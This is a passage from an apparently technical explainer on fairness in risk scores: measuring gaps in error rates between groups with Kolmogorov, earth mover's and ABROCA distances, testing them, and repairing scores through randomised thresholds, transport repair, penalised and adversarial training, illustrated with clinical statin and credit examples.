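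It is harder to know which range of cut-offs to cover. If a developer had guaranteed equal error rates for English statin cut-offs between 15% and 25%, the guarantee would have stopped applying when the official cut-off fell to 10%. Small changes to a cut-off can matter too. ID Tech Wire reports that, in a test of facial recognition software from another company, NEC, Black people had significantly more false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and below. South Wales Police had used the results at 0.6 to help justify returning to the technology.

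A finding of "no significant difference" at a strict threshold may also mean only that there were too few errors to compare. In the test of the Cognitec software, the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.85 were 0.6% for Black people and zero for White people, a difference too small for the National Physical Laboratory to call significant. The Home Office has since bought a replacement and says that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance." This assurance covers only certain thresholds, and would no longer apply if forces again chose a lower one because those thresholds gave them too few leads.

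## Measuring how far a score is from matching

Scores built from real data rarely satisfy separation exactly, so an auditor has to measure how far apart the groups' score distributions are, separately for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. This gives two numbers, the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

### The largest gap and the average gap

In the altered version of the three-valued score, 20% of group b's positives score 0.1 instead of 0.4. The true positive rate is therefore 0.9 in group a and 0.7 in group b at any threshold from 0.1 up to 0.4, and the rates are equal at every other threshold.

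The *Kolmogorov distance* is the largest gap at any threshold:

$$D_y = \max_t \big|P(R > t \mid A = a, Y = y) - P(R > t \mid A = b, Y = y)\big|.$$

Here the largest gap is 0.2 for the positives and 0 for the negatives. A developer who reports the 0.2 guarantees that the true positive rates will differ by at most 20 percentage points, wherever the clinic puts its threshold. The number doesn't show how many thresholds have a gap that large.

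The average gap does take this into account. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.2 over three tenths of the scale and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.06. Becker and colleagues divide by the range of the score. Over the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the same gap averages 0.086, so anyone comparing published figures needs to check which range the auditor used.

The gap between two groups can be small on average but large at one threshold. Suppose every positive scores 0.51 in group a and 0.49 in group b. The gap averaged over all thresholds is only 0.02, and so is the difference between the groups' average scores. But a clinic with a threshold of 0.5 treats all of group a's positives and none of group b's, so the Kolmogorov distance is 1. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses a case like this to show that average probabilities are a poor substitute for error rates. Averages can also differ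 widely when the error rates at a threshold match. If the positives score 0.99 in one group and 0.51 in the other, the averages differ by 0.48, although a threshold of 0.5 treats all the positives in both groups. Developers are tempted to use averages in training because an average changes smoothly as the model changes, whereas the number of people above a threshold jumps.

The extreme cases require many people to have nearly the same score. If neither group's density is ever above B, the gap cannot change by more than B per unit of score. A gap of height D then covers an area of at least D²/B, so on a scale from 0 to 1

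$$D \le \sqrt{B \times \text{average gap}}.$$

With B = 2 and an average gap of 0.01, the largest gap is at most 0.14, which would still be large for a clinic that uses the threshold where it occurs.

### Moving one distribution onto the other

Becker and colleagues prove that the average gap always equals the *earth mover's distance*, or Wasserstein distance, between the two groups' positives, divided by the length of the score scale. If we picture each group's positives as a pile of earth spread along the scale, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it travels. To turn group b's pile into group a's, we move 20% of it from 0.1 to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

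To see why, plot both true positive rates against the threshold and look at the area between the two curves. If we cut the area into vertical strips, the height of each strip is the gap at that threshold. If we cut it into horizontal strips, the length of each strip is the difference in score between people at the same rank in their groups. In the example, positives ranked between 10% and 30% from the bottom score 0.4 in group a and 0.1 in group b, and scores at all other ranks are equal, so the area is again 0.2 × 0.3. Matching people by rank also minimizes the total distance the earth moves, as Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) prove in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*. If two moves cross, swapping their destinations never increases the total distance.

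This measure is now used in lending. *findr* (2026), a method for building credit models, penalizes the earth mover's distance within each outcome because lenders' thresholds change with their capacity, their risk tolerance and the rules. *RECAST* (2026), a method for reconstructing a model from limited data, uses the same distance to measure Chen and Wu's threshold-invariant form of equalized odds.

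### How rescaling can hide a gap

Suppose the developer changes the middle score from 0.4 to 0.11 for everyone. The patients stay in the same order, and the clinic can still make every decision it could make before. The Kolmogorov distance is still 0.2, but the average gap falls from 0.06 to 0.002 because the gap now covers only a hundredth of the scale.

Becker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could do this on purpose, by shrinking the parts of the scale where the groups differ and stretching the parts where they don't. It can also happen unintentionally, because developers can express a logistic regression's result as a probability or as log odds, and the two versions rank people identically but have different average gaps.

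Their remedy is to draw the thresholds from the scores of actual people. They pick a person at random, say "yes" to everyone who scores higher, record the gap, and average it over all such picks. In the altered example, 890 of the 2,000 patients score 0.1. The gap is 0.2 if the random person is one of them and zero otherwise, so the average is 0.445 × 0.2 = 0.089. This average depends only on the order of the scores, so relabelling them without changing their order leaves it the same. For a continuous score, it equals the earth mover's distance after each score is replaced with its percentile in the whole population.

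A drawback of the rank-based version is that it depends on who is in the population. If group a's base rate fell from 50% to 30% and nothing else changed, 990 patients would score 0.1 and the measure would rise to 0.099, even though the error rates at every threshold would be the same. It can also give a lot of weight to thresholds that nobody uses. In the PREVENT data, 32% of people scored under 3%, the lowest cut-off in the cholesterol guideline, so about a third of the randomly drawn thresholds would be below that cut-off.

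### Results on the Adult data

The census records behind Becker and colleagues' model of who earned more than $50,000 form the Adult dataset, a standard test for fairness methods. Besides that logistic regression, they trained the same model without sex as an input, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They measured the average gaps between women and men in several ways:

| Average gap between women and men | Logistic regression | Without sex | XGBoost |
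|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates, thresholds drawn from people's scores | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| False positive rates, thresholds drawn from people's scores | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| True positive rates, thresholds spread evenly | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| False positive rates, thresholds spread evenly | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| ROC curves | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

In the two new models, as in the first, 98% of the gap between the ROC curves was in women's favour, although women had lower true and false positive rates than men at essentially every threshold applied to both groups.

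Removing sex from the logistic regression reduced the gap in true positive rates by about a third and the gap in false positive rates by about a quarter, with thresholds drawn from people's scores. An auditor who looked only at the ROC curves would also have missed this improvement, because the ROC gap barely changed.

The choice of thresholds also affects which gap is larger. For the logistic regression that used sex, the true positive rates differed more than the false positive rates when the thresholds were spread evenly, but less when they came from people's scores. Most people in the data earned under $50,000 and had low scores, so thresholds taken from those scores are mostly low. Nearly all high earners of both sexes pass low thresholds, which leaves little room for a gap in true positive rates. No model had the smallest gap in both rates. XGBoost had the smallest gap in true positive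 rates, even though it used sex, and the logistic regression without sex had the smallest gap in false positive rates.

### ABROCA

The last row of the table is a measure that education researchers call *ABROCA*, for "absolute between-ROC area". Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed it in 2019 for models that predict how students will do. If ROC_a(x) is the true positive rate that group a reaches when its false positive rate is x, then

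$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \big|\mathrm{ROC}_a(x) - \mathrm{ROC}_b(x)\big|\, dx.$$

Because it takes the absolute difference, ABROCA detects curves that cross even if the AUCs are equal.

In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) classify ABROCA as a measure of separation, but it measures whether the ROC curves match. For the blood test that reads one unit too high for group b, ABROCA is zero, even though the earth mover's distance is one unit, the size of the shift, and the Kolmogorov distance is 0.38 among both positives and negatives.

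Cross-group ROC curves would catch the shift in the blood test, but they can miss other differences between groups. Becker and colleagues made artificial scores in which the positives moved steadily further from the negatives, faster in one group than in the other. The gap between the two groups' positives kept growing, but neither kind of ROC curve showed it, because almost every positive already scored higher than every negative.

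### Gaps that arise by chance

Even if a score satisfied separation in the population, a sample would show some gap. All the measures above use absolute differences, so when the true gap is zero, sampling error can only raise the estimate.

Borchers and Baker simulated ABROCA for two groups of equal size with the same true ROC curve and an AUC of 0.8, drawing 1,000 samples at each test-set size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 people, 97.5% of the samples gave a value above 0.03, so a researcher who read the usual 95% interval naively would rule out the true value of zero. Chance produced even larger values when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data.

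The same ABROCA can be statistically significant in a large test set but not in a small one. Becker and colleagues got an ABROCA of 0.050 for the full logistic regression on the Adult data, where the test set had about 9,800 people and the p-value was below 0.01. They also got 0.050 for a model of German credit risk that left out sex, but the test set had only 300 borrowers and the p-value was 0.69.

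An auditor can calculate such p-values with a *permutation test*. If separation holds, then among people with the same outcome, group labels are unrelated to scores. The auditor shuffles the labels separately among the positives and among the negatives, then measures the gap again. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that shuffling within outcomes is valid even if the groups' base rates differ.

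Shuffling group labels across everyone can produce too many false alarms. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people, with base rates of 80% and 20%, and a classifier that found 90% of the positives in both. A test at the 5% level should have reported a difference in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 12%. The real groups have about 160 and 40 positives, which gives the gap in true positive rates a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. After the shuffle, each group has about 100 positives and the standard error is only 4.2 points, so ordinary chance gaps look unusually large. When they divided each gap by its estimated standard error, the false alarm rate fell to 4.9%.

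Ramdas and colleagues note that if a score is continuous and the groups match, the distribution of the Kolmogorov distance in large samples does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, so the auditor can check the measured distance against a standard table. The ordinary earth mover's distance lacks this property, but they restore it by ranking one group's members among the other's and measuring how far the ranks are from an even spread.

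The number of positives in the smaller group usually limits what an audit can detect. The Stanford test set has roughly 24 events among black patients, so the largest gap in true positive rates would have to exceed about 27 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, even if the auditor knew the other group's distribution perfectly. With three events, it would have to exceed 71 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a similar limit for demographic parity. If half of the population gets a "no", discrimination against a subgroup of ten is detectable only if at least nine of its members get a "no".

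ABROCA needs large samples too. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) tried fitting several standard distributions to ABROCA, found that none fitted, and proposed a permutation test instead. With 1,000 people in the test set, divided evenly between groups and outcomes, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 people were not enough. If one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, the test had little power to detect even a difference of 0.1 with 2,000 people. Many claims that a model is fair rest on samples smaller than this, so the researchers may simply have had too little data to find a difference.

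*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. If the observed gap is 0.20 and its confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.35, the "significant excess" is 0.05. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. This stops a developer from trying to fix gaps that are only noise in small groups, but it makes a poor main measure for an audit, because a group too small to test gets a perfect score. Reporting the interval would avoid this problem.

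### Density ratios for continuous outcomes

When the outcome is continuous, such as a student's grade average, an auditor can't simply count errors among people with the same outcome. One common method estimates a *density ratio*, which is how many times as common a prediction is in one group as in the other, among people with the same outcome. The auditor trains a classifier to guess each person's group from the prediction and the outcome, then calculates the ratio from the classifier's probabilities.

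Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) tested this method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets, ranked them by how badly they violated separation, and repeated the ranking using different classifiers to measure the violations. The rankings from plain logistic regression and from a version with a Gaussian kernel, which can fit curved boundaries, had a correlation of 0.89 on law students' grades, 0.12 on crime rates and −0.40 on insurance costs. Two close variants of logistic regression agreed almost perfectly with the plain version, but this is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because with only two inputs the three are nearly the same model.

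One problem is that the ratio becomes very large when the classifier is nearly certain. If the groups are the same size, raising a probability from 0.9990 to 0.9999 raises the ratio from 999 to 9,999, so a few people can dominate the average. In one test of demographic parity, capping the probabilities at 0.99 cut the estimate from 79.8 to 8.2. An auditor doesn't need this method for a yes-or-no outcome, because they can calculate the error rates at each threshold by counting.

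## Ways of making a score match

A developer whose score fails an audit can adjust the finished score or train a new one. The simplest adjustment, for a yes-or-no test that works better in one group than in the other, is to add random errors to the results of the better-served group. Suppose a clinic's test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in group a, and rates of 70% and 30% in group b. The clinic picks a quarter of group a's patients at random and flips their results. The true positive rate in group a becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the false positive rate becomes 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. Both rates now match those in group b, so the test satisfies equality of odds.

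Nobody in group b gains from this, and the share of correct results in group a falls from 90% to 70%. People dispute whether fairness could justify such a step. Hardt and colleagues show why no adjustment can improve group b's rates to match group a's. A rule that uses only the test result, the group and chance is defined by two probabilities in each group, the chance of a "yes" after a positive result and the chance of a "yes" after a negative one. As these vary between 0 and 1, group b's false and true positive rates cover a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (0.3, 0.7), (1, 1) and (0.7, 0.3). Group a's point, (0.1, 0.9), lies outside it. Group b's parallelogram lies inside group a's, so the groups can share any point that group b can reach and no others.

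### Randomised thresholds and the lowest curve

A score gives the clinic more options than a single test because each threshold gives another point on the ROC curve. The clinic can also reach any point on the straight line between two of these points by choosing at random between their thresholds. It can therefore reach any point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal.

Randomising can even do better than the score's own thresholds where the ROC curve dips below a straight line joining two of its points. In the altered version of the three-valued score, 30% of group b's positives score 0.1, 10% score 0.4 and 60% score 0.8. If the clinic treats everyone in group b who scores 0.4 or more, the false positive rate is 40% and the true positive rate is 70%. If it treats everyone who scores 0.8 and a random third of the rest, the false positive rate is still 40%, but the true positive rate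 is 0.6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 73%. Randomising does better here because patients in group b who score 0.4 are less likely to be positive than those who score 0.1.

Once the clinic has filled any dents in this way, each group can reach any true positive rate up to the height of its own curve at a given false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues therefore conclude that the best ROC curve all groups can share is the lowest of their curves at each false positive rate. If two curves cross, the limit switches from one group's curve to the other's at the crossing. If the score is uninformative in one group, the common curve is the diagonal, and decisions in every group are no better than a lottery.

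No group needs more than two thresholds for any one decision. Patients below the lower threshold get a "no", patients above the upper one get a "yes", and the clinic draws lots for those in between. Equal opportunity needs no lottery if the ROC curves are continuous, because each group can use the threshold at which it reaches the agreed true positive rate.

### From one decision to a whole score

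Hardt and colleagues' argument covers one decision at a time. Separation requires more, because a single score has to give the groups the same true and false positive rates at every threshold. If the clinic held an independent lottery for each threshold, a patient could get a "yes" at a strict threshold and a "no" at a lenient one, which no single score could produce.

The developer can merge scores to build a single score that follows the whole common curve. Suppose the common curve consists of straight pieces. The line through one of these pieces cuts off a cap from group a's curve where it runs below that curve. The developer removes the cap by giving the same new score to everyone between the two ends of the cut. The ROC curve is straight wherever people share a score, so the line replaces the cap. If one end of the cut falls among people with tied scores, the developer chooses at random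 which of them to include. After the developer has done this for every piece, group a's curve is exactly the common curve. The developer does the same for the other groups and then gives the same label to the same point of the curve in every group, which produces separation.

For the blurred test, this procedure uses two cuts and flips a quarter of group a's results, as before. For the altered three-valued score, it merges 0.1 and 0.4 in both groups and needs no randomization. The new score has two values, and 60% of positives and 10% of negatives in each group get the higher one. The AUC falls from 0.825 to 0.75 in group a. It rises from 0.735 to 0.75 in group b because merging replaces the dent in that group's ROC curve with a straight line.

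A curved target needs more and more cuts, but the conclusion is the same. This conclusion is a special case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. With two possible outcomes, one score can be made to match another using only randomness if and only if the first score's ROC curve, with any dents filled in, is nowhere below the second's.

### Why relabelling is not enough

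A developer might avoid lotteries by giving one group new scores that keep its members in the same order. This can match the two groups' score distributions among positives or among negatives, but it can match both only if the groups' ROC curves already coincide.

Suppose a blood test gives normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1. Negatives average 0 in both groups, while positives average 2 in group a and 1 in group b. At a threshold of 1, the false positive rate is 16% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 84% in group a and 50% in group b. Adding 1 to every reading in group b gives positives the same distribution in both groups, but at a threshold of 2 the false positive rate is 2% in group a and 16% in group b.

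For continuous scores, only one relabelling matches the groups' score distributions among negatives. The true positive rates then still differ wherever the groups' ROC curves have different heights, so no other relabelling would achieve equality of odds.

Adding noise can make the two groups' scores match where relabelling cannot. If the clinic adds normal noise with a variance of 3 to each reading in group a and halves the result, the negatives average 0, the positives average 1, and the variance is (1 + 3)/4 = 1. The readings for each outcome then have the same distribution as in group b, so they satisfy separation. But group a's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, and at a threshold of 1 the clinic misses half of group a's positives instead of 16%.

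### What a lottery does to individuals

Two patients in group a with identical readings can now get very different scores. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examine this effect in the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used. With two thresholds and a lottery between them, white applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the second is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance of a loan, and no white applicant has that same chance.

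They suggest letting the chance of approval rise smoothly with the score between the two thresholds. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 is then between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25, depending on the shape of the curve. This barely changes accuracy, which for white applicants was 82.42% with the fixed lottery and between 82.43% and 82.44% with the smooth curves. The differences in error rates between the races stayed close to zero.

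Under one of their smooth curves, a black applicant's chance of approval still rises by up to 42 percentage points per point of credit score, because the lottery covers only a narrow range of scores. A different curve reduces this to about 9 percentage points. Both curves still use a lottery, so two applicants with the same score and race can get different decisions.

Lotteries are also easy to undo. A loan officer who can rerun the program until it approves an applicant can approve everyone in the lottery. Tang and Zhang (2022) warn in *Attainability and Optimality* that users may turn random predictions back into fixed ones and so lose the equal error rates.

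### When a rule without chance can comply

Tang and Zhang also work out when a developer can do without a lottery. For a yes-or-no decision, they find two conditions. Each decision must occur in every group, and among people with the same outcome, the kinds of people who get a "yes" must make up the same share of every group. The second condition nearly restates the definition of equality of odds feature by feature, so it gives a developer little new guidance. But it shows how restrictive equality of odds is without a lottery when a model distinguishes only a few kinds of people. A clinic that has only the test from the start of this section and avoids chance can choose separately for each group whether to follow the result, reverse it, treat everyone or treat nobody. The groups' error rates match only if the clinic treats everyone in both groups or nobody in either.

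A model with detailed records has more ways to make its score match. For example, it could use the last digit of a blood reading instead of a coin flip. This rule is formally deterministic, but it treats similar patients as arbitrarily as a coin flip would.

Their result for continuous outcomes is more surprising. Suppose a feature X depends on the group plus some noise. The outcome depends on X, on a hidden factor that also varies with the group, and on further noise. If the noise in X and the combined noise in the outcome are not both normally distributed, no linear prediction that gives any weight to X can satisfy separation, however much data the developer has. (This assumes that X affects the outcome and that the outcome is related to the group.)

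They simulated data of this kind and trained two neural networks with a penalty for violating separation. One of the networks also received a random number as an input. A statistical test rejected separation almost every time for the ordinary network, but often failed to reject it for the one with the random input. This does not prove that separation held, particularly since the training sets were small. On real data about crime in American communities, the random input helped a neural network but not a linear model. A linear model only adds the noise to the rest of the prediction, and if the rest violates separation, adding noise unrelated to the group cannot fix it.

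Tang and Zhang prove that if predictions can be partly random, some informative rule with equal error rates across groups exists under mild conditions, for both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes. They add that a yes-or-no classifier adjusted to equalize error rates performs no better, and often worse, than the original did in the group where it did worst.

### FROC

Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024), in *FROC*, turn the geometry of randomised thresholds into an algorithm that covers many thresholds at once. Their goal is approximate equality, which they call "ε-equalized ROC". At every threshold t, the gap between the groups' false positive rates plus the gap between their true positive rates should be at most ε:

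$$|FPR_a(t) - FPR_b(t)| + |TPR_a(t) - TPR_b(t)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Their formal definition compares the heights of the two ROC curves at the same false positive rate, whereas the inequality above compares the groups' rates at the same threshold. A blood test that reads one unit too high for everyone in group b would satisfy the formal definition with ε = 0, even though its error rates differ between the groups at every threshold. But their explanation, their algorithm and an appendix all compare the groups at equal thresholds, so they presumably mean the inequality above. With ε = 0, that inequality is separation.

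The algorithm assumes that one group's curve is above the other's and works in four steps:

1. Record both groups' error rates at k evenly spaced thresholds, and join each group's points with straight lines.
2. Leave the lower curve alone. Around each of its points, draw the diamond of all points within a distance of ε, measured as in the inequality.
3. Move the upper group's point for the same threshold to the edge of that diamond. If the upper curve crosses the diamond, use a crossing point. If the diamond lies wholly below the curve, use its top or left corner, whichever costs less area under the curve.
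4. Produce the new error rates by a lottery between the original decision, an automatic "yes" and an automatic "no".

The test has true and false positive rates of 90% and 10% in group a, and 70% and 30% in group b. With ε set to 0.1, the top corner of the diamond has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. To reach it, the clinic follows the test for 62.5% of group a's patients, treats another 23.75% whatever the result, and leaves the remaining 13.75% untreated. The AUC in group a falls from 0.90 to 0.75. It would fall to 0.70 if the groups had to match exactly.

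Vummintala and colleagues prove that the algorithm keeps as much AUC as possible if the curves really are made of straight pieces and two other conditions hold. The upper curve must cross each diamond at most twice, and at each threshold the upper group's false positive rate must lie between the lower group's rates at the two neighbouring thresholds. The second condition is very hard to meet when k is large, because neighbouring thresholds then have nearly the same rates, so the two groups' false positive rates must almost match before the repair begins. COMPAS, whose false positive rates differ widely by race, would fail this condition on any fine grid, but a coarse grid approximates the curves badly. When the conditions fail, the algorithm still produces approximately equal rates but may lose more accuracy than necessary.

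The method uses a separate lottery for each threshold, so a developer who wants one consistent score also has to coordinate the lotteries, for instance by merging scores as described above.

In Vummintala and colleagues' test on the Adult census data, the largest difference between women's and men's curves under a logistic regression was 0.08. Setting ε to 0.05 reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. But 0.08 looks too small to be a gap at equal thresholds, because Becker and colleagues found larger average gaps in both error rates for a logistic regression on the same data. If 0.08 is the vertical distance between the curves, the experiment shows that the curves moved closer together but gives little evidence about error rates at a common threshold. Across their experiments, Vummintala and colleagues report a fairness gain of 7% to 8% with at most a 2% drop in accuracy. Much of their evidence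 on fairness uses "disparate impact", which compares how often each group gets a "yes" and is therefore closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds.

### Transport repair

Knowing each patient's outcome would help to match positives with positives and negatives with negatives, but nobody knows it on the day of the visit. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by moving each group's whole score distribution, positives and negatives together.

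Their repair adjusts scores by rank within each group. Suppose group a makes up 60% of the population, and the patient at the 70th percentile of group a scores 0.5 while the patient at the 70th percentile of group b scores 0.3. A full repair gives both patients the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. Doing this at every percentile gives the two groups the same overall score distribution while moving the scores as little as possible. A partial repair moves each score a fraction λ of the way to the weighted average. With λ = ½, the two patients get 0.46 and 0.36.

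A full repair produces demographic parity at every threshold, which is usually the wrong target here. If a score already satisfies separation and the base rates differ, the overall distributions should differ too, and any repair does harm. If the base rates are equal and one group's readings are all one unit too high, a full repair produces exact separation. So the developer chooses the λ that minimizes the average gap in error rates among past patients with known outcomes. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that this gap is a convex function of λ, so a simple search finds the minimum. After that, the clinic needs only a patient's score and group to apply the repair.

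The repair for continuous scores preserves the order within each group, so it has the same limits as any relabelling. It can still help a great deal when most of the disparity comes from a shift between the groups' scores. On census records of who earned more than $50,000, with groups defined by race, the repair cut the average gap in true positive rates from 0.219 to 0.025 and the largest gap from 0.430 to 0.068. The overall AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.816 because the repair changes how members of different groups rank against each other. The best λ was about 0.73.

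Their results for equality of odds are less convincing because they add each group's false negative rate to its false positive rate and compare the sums, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For the blood test that reads one unit too high, the sum at a threshold of 1.5 is 38% in both groups, so this measure doesn't detect the violation, just as the difference between the true and false positive rates didn't. On this measure, the repair reduced the average gap between races from 0.142 to 0.021, but part of that reduction could be due to cancellation. In a second test, with groups defined by sex, the gap fell only from 0.035 to 0.032. They could have avoided the problem by averaging the gaps in each error rate separately and adding the two averages, and their convexity result would still have applied.

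### Adjusting afterwards or training for it

Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting a finished score loses nothing if the score equals the true probability of the event given everything known about the patient, including the group. With such a score, a clinic can imitate any fair rule that uses the full record. For each patient, it draws at random another patient from the same group with the same score, and does whatever the rule would have done with that other patient's record. The two patients have the same risk, so the imitation has the same error rates as the original rule while using only the score, the group and chance. The same method can imitate a whole score, so the best matched score that anyone could train can be obtained by adjusting the true risk.

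Real scores only approximate the true risk. Hardt and colleagues show that, if no error has a loss above 1, adjusting an imperfect score instead of the true risk raises the average loss by at most 2√2 times the largest difference between their error rates, over all thresholds, groups and outcomes. A difference of 5 percentage points could raise the average loss by up to 0.14. This guarantee is loose, since a clinic using an unadjusted score may well have an average loss below 0.14.

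Adjustment compares less well with training when a developer has kept only yes-or-no decisions. Tang and Zhang prove that adjusting a classifier's decisions is equivalent to training a fair classifier under extra restrictions, so training with the full record is never worse and is usually better. Both results can be true because a risk score contains information that a yes-or-no decision omits.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) try to combine the two approaches in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They train a model's internal features so that changing the thresholds later reduces accuracy as little as possible. An operator can then tighten the fairness requirement without retraining. In their experiments, this method was better than ordinary adjustment and roughly equal to methods that retrain for each requirement. But it aims at demographic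 parity for a single decision, so it does not match score distributions within outcomes.

### Training with penalties at chosen points

Vogel and colleagues build matching into training but demand it only at chosen points. For the positives, they take the threshold that a share α of one group exceeds and measure how far the other group's share is from α. They do the same for the negatives. The training objective is the AUC minus a penalty for each of these gaps:

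$$\text{AUC} - \sum_k \lambda_k\, \big|\text{gap among negatives at } \alpha_k\big| - \sum_k \lambda_k'\, \big|\text{gap among positives at } \alpha_k\big|.$$

The method replaces each jump in the share of people above a threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, to allow training in small steps. Every 50 steps, the program measures the gaps on a separate set of people. If the two groups' shares are close to each other but far from α, it moves the threshold. Otherwise it changes the weight on the gap, so that the next steps push the groups' shares together.

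The table gives results for people who were not in the training data. The threshold is the score that a quarter of one group exceeds, which is one of the two thresholds used.

| Data | AUC, without → with penalties | Gap among negatives | Gap among positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.29 → 0.00 |
| Adult, by sex | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.36 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
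| German credit, by sex | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.01 |
| Bank marketing, by age | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.18 → 0.05 | 0.04 → 0.21 |

The COMPAS row is the most striking. Without the penalties, 57% of black non-reoffenders scored above a threshold that only 25% of other non-reoffenders exceeded. The penalties closed almost all of this gap and lowered AUC by only two points. On the Adult data, they produced a similar improvement but lowered AUC by twice as much.

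In the bank marketing data, the task was to predict which customers would take out a savings product, and the groups were people aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. With the penalty, the gap among negatives shrank, but the gap among positives grew from 0.04 to 0.21. This can happen because a penalty only discourages gaps, so the program can still allow one if that reduces another or improves the AUC. A stronger penalty might have helped, since the experiments used the same moderate strength on all four datasets.

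Vogel and colleagues also prove that the trained score approaches the best one available as the number of people grows, but their bound on the gap depends heavily on the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the Stanford records, black patients who had a heart attack or stroke make up about 0.1% of all patients. With 250,000 patients and 95% confidence, one term of the bound is at least 10. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless here, and a developer with data like this has to rely on testing.

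### An adversary that predicts the group

Matching the whole distribution by penalties would take a great many points. Adversarial training replaces them with a second neural network, the adversary. The first network produces the score R from a patient's record. The adversary receives R and the true outcome Y, and learns to predict the patient's group A. Developers train the two together, so that the first network learns to predict the outcome well while making the adversary predict the group badly:

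$$\min_{\text{score}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \big[\text{loss in predicting } Y\big] - \lambda\,\big[\text{adversary's loss in predicting } A \text{ from } R \text{ and } Y\big].$$

The adversary needs the outcome as an input because base rates differ between groups. The outcome alone therefore gives some information about the group, and separation requires only that the score add none. In the altered version of the three-valued example, 71% of all positives belong to group a. Among positives who score 0.4, the share is 150 of 170, or 88%, while among those who score 0.1 it is 50 of 110, or 45%. An adversary would learn this difference, and the first network could then lower the adversary's accuracy only by changing how it scores the positives.

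If the adversary is as good as possible and its loss is the usual logarithmic one, that loss equals the uncertainty about the group that remains once the score and outcome are known. Subtracting it from the uncertainty that remains when only the outcome is known gives the mutual information between score and group within each outcome. The second quantity is fixed by the data, so the first network is in effect minimising

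$$\big[\text{loss in predicting } Y\big] + \lambda\, I(R; A \mid Y).$$

The information term is zero exactly when the score satisfies separation. A larger λ brings the groups' distributions closer together and usually makes the predictions worse. With a very large λ, the network can achieve a low training loss by giving everyone the same score.

Adversarial training needs the outcome and the group only while the model is being trained, which makes it attractive where the law restricts the use of race or sex in decisions. Pfohl and colleagues trained their statin model this way, and the results depended on how much weight they gave the adversary.

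In practice, the adversary is never the best possible one, and if it is too small or learns too slowly, it can miss differences that remain between the groups' score distributions. Some developers avoid a second network by penalising a fixed measure of distance instead. *findr* uses the earth mover's distance, and Tang and Zhang use a statistic that measures how far the prediction and the group are from being independent given the outcome. A developer who uses an adversary can check the finished score by freezing it, training a new and larger adversary on it, and testing that adversary on patients not used in training. If the new adversary predicts the group better than is possible from the outcome alone, the score still violates separation.

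## What happened when clinical risk models were made to match

Pfohl and colleagues tried adversarial training on the records of 250,509 Stanford patients aged 40 or over who had no history of cardiovascular disease and no recent prescription for a cholesterol-lowering drug. Over an average of 2.9 years, 3,388 of them had a heart attack, a stroke or fatal coronary heart disease, a base rate of 1.35%. The researchers described each patient by 200,407 yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain diagnosis, prescription or test appeared in the record. They left out test results, so a model could use the fact that a doctor had measured a patient's cholesterol but not the reading.

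They trained four neural networks. The standard one only predicted the event. The other three each had an adversary as well, which predicted the patient's race, gender or age band from the score and the outcome. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for every network. For each adversarial network, they kept the combination whose score distributions matched best in the validation data, among those with a validation AUC above 0.7. The table compares the standard model with each matched model on the 10% of patients set aside for testing.

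| Standard → matched | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance, no event | 0.00905 → 0.00109 | 0.0107 → 0.00098 | 0.0277 → 0.00162 |
| Earth mover's distance, event | 0.0264 → 0.00934 | 0.0144 → 0.00259 | 0.0363 → 0.0189 |
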